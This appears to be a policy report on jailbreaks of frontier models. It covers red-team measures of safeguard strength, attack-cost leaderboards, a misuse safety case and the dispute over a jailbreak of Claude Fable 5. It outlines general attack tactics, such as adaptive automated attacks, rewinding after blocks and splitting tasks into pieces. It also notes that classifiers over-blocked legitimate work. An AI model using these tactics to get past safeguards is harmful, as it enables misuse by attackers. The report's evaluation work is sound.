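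Finally, an institute can find flaws without being able to repair them. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that attack research was flourishing while progress on defences was slow, and the poisoning study ended with a call for others to work on defences. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI went further. It recommended a type of defence and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to develop and test it. An institute that plans from the start to work on defences has a better claim to public money than one that only develops attacks.

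The case for government work is therefore strongest when the research needs access that others lack and will improve tests the institute has to run anyway. Boundary Point Jailbreaking meets both conditions. The case is weaker for the poisoning study, since a company or a well-funded university could have trained the same models without special access, although few universities could easily pay for it. Schwinn and colleagues want academics to favour reproducible work on open models over record-breaking attacks on closed ones, which would leave the closed models to teams with privileged access. CAISI has a smaller budget, so it would probably do best to concentrate on adapting attacks to the models it is already testing, and to take on general research when a test reveals a weakness that several developers seem to share.

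## Measuring safeguard strength and deciding on release

A successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail. Before releasing a model, the developer also needs to know how hard the attack was to find and how many people could repeat it. Testers use four main measures: the share of harmful requests in a fixed test that get past the safeguards, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, the money an attacker would have to spend, and the number of warning flags the attacker triggers.

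### What each measure misses

Testing a model on a fixed set of requests and attacks is easy to repeat and makes models easy to compare, but the resulting success rate doesn't account for attacks outside the set. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives an example. An outside partner sent the launch version harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them, but UK AISI tested the same version of the safeguards and had a working jailbreak within a few hours.

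*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern using 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Attacks that only disguised a request almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that kept adapting to the model's replies.

A low success rate may also mean that the model couldn't do the task in the first place. To rule this out, Anthropic built its cyber tests from tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two weaker models without Fable 5's safeguards, could usually complete.

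The number of hours an expert needs to break the safeguards comes closer to what a developer wants to know, which is how much work an attacker must do to get useful help. But the figure depends on who the expert is and what access they have. It also counts only the time needed to find a jailbreak, and once someone shares a universal one, the next person may need only minutes to use it.

Estimating how much money it would take to break a safeguard lets evaluators compare human and automated attacks, and officials can compare the figure with what a criminal group might be able to afford. But the estimate usually assumes that the attacker already has the right tools, and it leaves out the risk of getting caught, which may deter people more than the expense.

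Warning flags do capture that risk, but they are hard to combine with the other measures. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* proposes converting them into time. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but the developer tells them whenever it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded hours. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the testers can't try. The conversion works only if the developer acts on its flags in practice, and it provides little information about people who receive a finished jailbreak.

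### From words to hours

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, reported tests of the model's built-in safeguards. The US team got past them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. The UK team added its own jailbreaks and found that it could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards. The institutes' summary gives percentages for the model's skill at hacking and programming but none for its safeguards, so it offers no baseline for judging whether later models' safeguards improved.

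A year later, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave the details behind the rise in expert effort that Davies described, from 10 minutes to seven hours, about a 40-fold increase. It compares two unnamed models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The attacks were similarly effective, since the older model complied with 98% of the harmful requests and the newer one with 89%.

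The tester found and applied a publicly known vulnerability against the older model, while the newer one required a new and more complex jailbreak. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore show only that one developer hadn't fixed a known vulnerability. The comparison also involves just two models and one successful search on each. Even if an expert's searches succeeded at a steady rate, averaging one jailbreak every seven hours, about one search in ten would finish within 45 minutes and one in ten would take more than 16 hours. A single search is enough to show that a safeguard lasts hours rather than minutes, but not to support a precise ratio.

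Progress was also uneven. On one model, the AI Security Institute needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes to find one for another kind of harmful request. A figure for biology is therefore a poor guide to how well the same product resists requests for help with hacking. The institute found a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, in 20 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public red-teaming contest, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the improvements mainly to the effort developers put into their defences.

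### What finding nothing proves

By January 2026, Anthropic could report that red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak for its improved defences after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The red-teamers did find some narrower jailbreaks.

A search that finds nothing still puts a limit on how easy the jailbreak can be to find. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The probability of finding none in 1,700 hours is then

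e^(−1,700λ)

This probability falls to 5% when 1,700λ is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/1,700 per hour, or one universal jailbreak every 570 hours. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The true rate could be far lower or even zero, so the bound is not a best guess.

For one person, 570 hours is about 14 weeks of work at 40 hours a week. That may be enough to discourage a lone amateur, but a popular model has many users. If 100 people each spent one such week on the problem, their 4,000 hours would produce about seven universal jailbreaks at the upper-bound rate. To lower the bound to one jailbreak in 10,000 hours, testers would need 30,000 hours without a success, and they would have to start again whenever the developer changed the safeguards substantially.

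The calculation assumes that the testers' search resembles a real attacker's. One of several reasons to doubt this is that hours of attack aren't interchangeable. The red-teamers averaged nearly two attempts a minute, which suggests many short attempts or a good deal of automation. UK AISI, by contrast, spent months developing Boundary Point Jailbreaking before the method produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, and published it only a month after Anthropic's result. Most of that time would have counted as hours without success, but the chance of a breakthrough was presumably rising as the team learned, so a steady success rate describes such work poorly.

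The 1,700 hours are also a cumulative total. If the red-teamers spread them over several versions of the defence, fewer hours apply to the version that customers use, and the bound for that version is weaker. Real attackers may have more skill, stronger motives or better AI tools than the testers, or may get a jailbreak from someone else. Other differences could make attackers slower, since most criminals lack the testers' expertise and have to worry about bans. The 570-hour figure is therefore best read as applying only to those testers and the way they worked.

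### The disputed result on Fable 5

In April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Two months later it tested the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, and accounts of what it found differ. CNAS wrote that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. It cited both this and the GPT-5.5 result as evidence that Boundary Point Jailbreaking had begun "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". Anthropic summarized the findings by saying that the safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

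The system card includes UK AISI's full statement, which settles most of the disagreement. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had a version for agentic work, in which the model uses software tools to carry out many steps. With this version, the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but the testers couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic launched the model.

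The institute did not call the jailbreak universal. It also warned that the results were interim and that the time involved did not measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models, because the team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. CNAS's comparison with GPT-5.5 is therefore not valid. Another result in the system card is evidence against CNAS's claim about easier discovery. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, spent roughly five days trying to apply Boundary Point Jailbreaking to very similar safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, although it got some answers to single questions.

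Anthropic's summary is also incomplete. The company expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers met or nearly met that standard against attackers who need the model to finish a long hacking operation, but fell well short against those who need only answers to single questions. How much those answers matter depends on whether the attacker could do the remaining work alone.

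Anthropic's bug bounties had suggested a stronger defence. By 5 June 2026, participants in a public contest run with Gray Swan had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks represents roughly 1,000 hours of effort. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that each worked on a single task, both of them simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak gives an upper bound of about one per 330 hours. But the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private contest on Fable 5 succeeded. That contest was so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested, so a lack of successes in such contests may partly reflect a lack of effort.

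Participants also worked under restrictions that many attackers wouldn't face. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. When the classifiers blocked them, they couldn't rewind the conversation and try something else. Trajectory Labs built its own software for repeated attempts and got the protected version of Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also got past the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but not with a method that worked on other tasks. The contrast with the bounty suggests that the attackers' tools mattered more than their total hours.

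Anthropic tested the effect of such tools with an automated attacker built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker could take up to 400 turns, rewind after a block and break a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their ordinary safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. Because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same, this is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than its predecessors', though it doesn't show how well they would work against a better attacker.

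### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Developers usually test their own models in their own ways, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

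The team tested the attacks using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team tested in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of a sample of eight requests in one category, then on at least half of another 24. The team ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the category, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

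| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be caused by grading errors. Three automated graders judged each answer. When the team compared their judgements with people's on 600 examples, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

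The dollar figures need more care. The $58 and $278 are the total amounts spent on random attacks divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and make sure it was reliable:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The estimate accounts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick don't give an attacker ten independent chances. It also includes the cost of checking each jailbreak. An attacker needs about 103 trials to be statistically confident that a jailbreak meets the 75% standard, so discarding weak candidates after a few trials saves money. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206, depending on the category, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581.

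Neither range includes biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every category it tested. That overstates the result, because neither random nor expert-guided attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The estimates also depend heavily on how the attacker works. If the attacker runs the full check on every candidate instead of screening them first, the typical cost rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order under all the assumptions the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

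The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three, applied to attacks instead of hours. It is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which is harder to break. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised the figure, even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

FAR.AI used its set of attacks to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered combination of these attacks reliably produces dangerous help. FAR.AI argues that any frontier developer could meet the standard with methods its competitors already use and have described publicly. FAR.AI also suggests governments could buy only models that meet the standard.

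Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it. Anyone who can collect and combine public techniques can jailbreak a model that fails, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a patient expert, because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that learn from the model's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It also tests only conversations, not agents. UK AISI's partial success against Fable 5 is therefore compatible with FAR.AI's failure to break it. The ranking also doesn't count false alarms, and Fable 5's classifiers blocked an unusual amount of legitimate work.

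FAR.AI ran these tests before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The companies' statements about the newer safeguards, such as Anthropic's report of no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, are hard to place on any of these scales.

### From attack effort to a release decision

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to weigh the measured strength of its safeguards against the skill and persistence of the likely attackers. Safeguards that withstand experts for several days may be strong enough to stop impatient amateurs but far too weak against attackers with months to spare. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how to get from such measurements to a release decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI wrote this one in 2025 with researchers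 from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the research training programme MATS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and presents it as one possible approach.

The hypothetical attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards reduce the danger by using up the attacker's time. For any given situation, the annual risk is

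R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability that someone who spends time t will succeed. The integral is just the average chance of success over all attackers.

Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the model, and use capability tests to estimate it for an unprotected version. The red team's results then provide the curve for the protected version. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on the unprotected model. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r) days. The model assumes that the attacker ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

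p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk without any model. The developer releases the model only if the uplift is below a threshold chosen in advance.

The following example illustrates the steps with invented numbers. Suppose that red-teamers spend a day and a half getting past the safeguards for every day of useful help, and that bans would add another half-day. Each day of useful help then takes three days in total, so an attacker would get as much from three months with the protected model as from one month with an unprotected one. Suppose also that there are 100 attempts a year and that each success causes $100 million of damage.

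| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.35** | **2.8** | **0.7** |
| **Expected damage a year** | | **$35 million** | **$280 million** | **$70 million** |

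The safeguards prevent the 60 least patient attackers from succeeding. In a month, these attackers get only about 10 days' worth of help, and the safety case assumes that any successful attempt takes at least two weeks. The more patient attackers still benefit, but much less than they would from an unprotected model.

The unprotected model adds $245 million a year to the damage that would happen anyway, while the protected one adds $35 million. If the developer had set a threshold of $50 million, it could release the protected model but not the unprotected one.

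The developer's work continues after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks. The safety case requires continuous red-teaming, with testers who watch for jailbreaks circulating online and can buy them on the black market. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulated test of this deadline, a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. With the example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to use it.

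### The weakest inputs

The favourable verdict in the example is sensitive to how much extra time an attacker needs. If the attacker needs one extra day per day of help instead of two, the uplift rises to about $70–90 million, depending on how one estimates the success rates between the times in the table, and the model fails the test. An error of that size is plausible because results depend heavily on the testers' tools and access.

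The example also assumes that the effort needed to evade the safeguards keeps growing with the number of requests. That fits narrow jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak only has to be developed once. Even if that took 570 hours, or about 14 working weeks, an attacker with nine months would have more than half the time left to use the model freely. If someone then published the jailbreak, others could use it with almost no effort, and the expected damage would rise towards the $280 million a year expected without safeguards. The safety case therefore depends on the developer hearing about the jailbreak quickly, which is least likely if a criminal group keeps it private.

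A one-month deadline also doesn't help when a few requests could cause serious harm within days. The researchers leave such threats as an open problem. The problem limits the method more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, which take longer to make.

Red-teaming can't measure how many people will try to misuse the model or how much damage they would do, and the estimated uplift is proportional to both. With 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the uplift in the example doubles to $70 million and the developer can't release the model, even though the safeguards are the same. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so experts have few past cases on which to base an estimate.

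The safety case compares the risk with the model to the risk without it, so the result also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a rival already offers an equally capable model with almost no protection. Attackers could use that one, so the expected damage would be about $280 million whether or not the new model appeared. The new model's uplift would be close to zero, and its developer could pass the test with very weak safeguards. Several developers could each reason this way and together keep the danger high. FAR.AI's results make this a practical concern, because an attacker who fails against Fable 5 can try another company's model. Whoever sets a threshold should therefore state whether the baseline includes competing products.

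Finally, the argument covers only novices following one route to harm. Anthropic also worries about well-resourced groups, but covering them would require a separate safety case. They might buy tools, hire experts and work on several accounts at once, so time alone would be a poor measure of how well the safeguards stop them.

The researchers describe the calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That is reasonable if the developer publishes a range of results and the assumptions behind them. In the example, readers could see that the decision depends on the evasion time and the number of attackers, and could challenge either figure. They would have much less to examine if the developer said only that experts failed to break the model for several days. But a single estimate of $35 million, presented without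 the alternatives, would suggest more precision than anyone has.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to make sure safety and security measures keep pace with development.

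In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Customers keep access to Anthropic's existing models. The delay affects how Anthropic builds a model and is separate from the pause, which concerns who may use a finished one.

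The pause applies to general release, so it still appears to allow offering new models to vetted organisations, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. In the safety case's terms, a limited release reduces the number of attackers who can reach the model. A developer can control that number more directly than it can measure how long its safeguards would hold.

"Better filters" could mean filters that stop more attacks or that block fewer harmless requests. To show that new filters are harder to defeat, Anthropic could ask the same red team to attack the old and new versions with the same tools, access and time, and publish the hours, flags and false-alarm rate for both.

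## Rating a jailbreak and deciding how to respond

When someone finds a jailbreak in a released model, the developer has to judge how serious it is and decide whether to patch the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government faced this choice over Claude Fable 5. They had about a day and no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, and they reached opposite conclusions.

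### The Fable 5 case by date

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to get help from the model that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the finding on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

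On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

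The directive relied on export-control law. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This use of the law surprised lawyers because the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In July, the head of the department's export bureau told Congress that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

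Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks.

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, while the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the government could choose who used it, whereas Fable was for the general public. On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

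### Two views of the same jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In his account, reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed export controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would not have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A source close to Anthropic gave a different account, saying that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

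An official also complained, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken. Anthropic had acknowledged that possibility at launch. The same complaint would apply to every frontier model on the market, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had produced nothing new. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Its later tests of weaker models supported this. The report contained one demonstration of an exploit, which the first statement had not mentioned, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce it.

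Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and co-author of the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped with a related, routine defensive task. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and that the safeguards had not really failed. Anthropic chose Moussouris, who also signed an open letter against the export controls, but Luta Security's account gives outsiders more to judge than anything the government released.

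The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the flaws Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done. A demonstration on easy flaws shows the least that a jailbreak can extract from a model, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention trying the technique on flaws that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could find. While Anthropic rated the answers Amazon got, officials seem to have worried more about what someone might get next from the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that they did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar set by Mythos.

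The government also had concerns besides the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. An agreed severity scale would have given the two sides a common way to discuss Amazon's finding, but it might not have prevented the directive.

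### The repair

Anthropic says that its new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

That would matter a great deal for a dangerous technique. Here, Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need, and that its monitoring could also detect a long series of blocked attempts.

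Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier leaves the model's abilities unchanged and does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The classifier also sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit. Rerouting makes sense if the aim is to keep users away from Fable 5's additional skill, but Opus 4.8 may still give them the help that Amazon got.

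Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to block this behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, who need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes.

The public knows CAISI's favourable verdict on the old and new safeguards only through Anthropic. CAISI does not appear to have published a report, so outsiders can't check what it tested or whether it tried variations on Amazon's technique. The verdict doesn't explain the government's decisions, because it was favourable to both the safeguards in place before the ban and the new ones that led to its end. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, in which Lutnick attributed the ban's withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

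### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that had access to Mythos, and published the draft in July 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale was based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to compare software flaws.

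The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were five times more serious, for example, a Critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a Low one.

An assessor starts by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
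|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level results, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Nothing that existing tools can't do |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Many different tasks | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
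| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Already public, or very easy to find | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could give experts something valuable and still take great patience to operate. Unreliable answers also reduce the capability gain, because an attacker who needs expertise to pick out the few correct ones must already have the skill that the model was supposed to provide.

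If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into an initial level. The assessor may raise that level but not lower it.

Adding the scores can hide a serious danger, which is one reason to allow increases in the level. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first gives an attacker expert-level help with one target, while the second is slightly useful in several ways. Anthropic lists three circumstances that could justify a higher level: a single answer is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known flaws.

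Anthropic doesn't explain why an assessor can't lower the level, but the rule is sensible for a company grading its own product. Without it, the company could calculate an embarrassing score and then find reasons to disregard it. The rule applies only to the total, though, and not to the scores that go into it, so a developer who wanted a low rating could still argue that the capability gain was zero and end the assessment there.

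On Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique, an assessment would end roughly there, because if weaker models can do everything in the report, the jailbreak is CJS-0 no matter how many people know about it or how easy it is to use. An assessor who thought the technique could also unlock Fable 5's rarer skills would have to score all four axes.

### The same behaviour at different dates

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging tool Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at different times.

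In the versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the assessor goes on to score the other axes. The assessor could also raise the final level, because the answer would reveal a new, critical flaw in widely used software.

In the present-day version, the model gives the same answer to the same jailbreak. But the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because the assessor is making a new calculation based on the tools that exist now.

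A CJS rating needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. It can also rise over time, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but that score would go up as soon as the technique leaked. CVSS separates a software flaw's lasting properties from those that change, so people can update the changing part without redoing the rest. The CJS draft combines both in one number, which is simpler to communicate but harder to interpret a few months later.

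### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes:

- **Universality** is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth** is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent.
- **Unlocks** covers how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is mild or already available to help with severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
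- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Universality and unlocks are close to Anthropic's breadth and capability gain, respectively. Diffusion covers discoverability and part of ease of weaponization, since a technique spreads further if less skilled groups can reproduce it. Depth has no direct equivalent on the CJS scale, though it would have helped describe UK AISI's attack on Fable 5. The testers had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to agentic tasks. An assessor using the CJS scale would have to fit this difference into the scores for capability gain or ease of weaponization.

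CNAS gives no scores and no rule for combining the axes, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall severity. It does propose that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce each attack and variations on it, and test them on models from different companies. In June, such tests could have shown whether Amazon's technique gave access to anything that only Fable 5 could do.

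CNAS also lists several possible responses. A developer could patch the jailbreak, make broader changes to its safeguards, limit access to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences. CNAS says that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, but doesn't say which rating should lead to which step. In its draft, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but doesn't say at what level it would withdraw a model, which was the question in June.

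### Who sets the baseline

Both schemes compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, so the rating depends on which existing tools are included in the comparison. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable public resources. In its account of the Amazon technique, Anthropic also includes other AI models.

Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were Anthropic's own, so a developer's past releases can lower the severity rating of jailbreaks in its next model. A competitor's weak safeguards can have the same effect. In FAR.AI's July tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. If an assessor counts what those models will do after an easy jailbreak, a flaw in a better-protected model of similar ability looks less important. That may accurately describe what attackers gain from the flaw, but it rewards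 developers when a competitor's safeguards are weak.

The comparison can also be unfair. Finding a flaw in a million lines of code is much harder than finding it in a file that someone has already identified as suspicious. If testers take a flaw that the stronger model found and show the weaker model the relevant file, they have already done much of the searching. Every model should get the same code, hints and number of attempts, and the tests should include harder problems than those in the original report.

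An assessor could handle the uncertainty by publishing two ratings, one measured against tools that anyone can use without a jailbreak and one measured against those tools plus other companies' jailbroken models. Officials would see from a large gap between the two that fixing one product won't remove the danger. Publishing both would also make it harder for a developer to choose whichever baseline gives the lower score.

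### Whether developers should grade themselves

The developer is usually best placed to assess a jailbreak quickly, because it can inspect the model's logs, reproduce the jailbreak with different safeguards switched off and check whether anyone else has used it. Waiting for an outside body's assessment could delay an urgent fix.

But a developer also has a strong interest in a low rating. In June, Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The other parties would not have been ideal judges either, since Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a seller of cloud services to the government, and the administration had spent months in conflict with the company.

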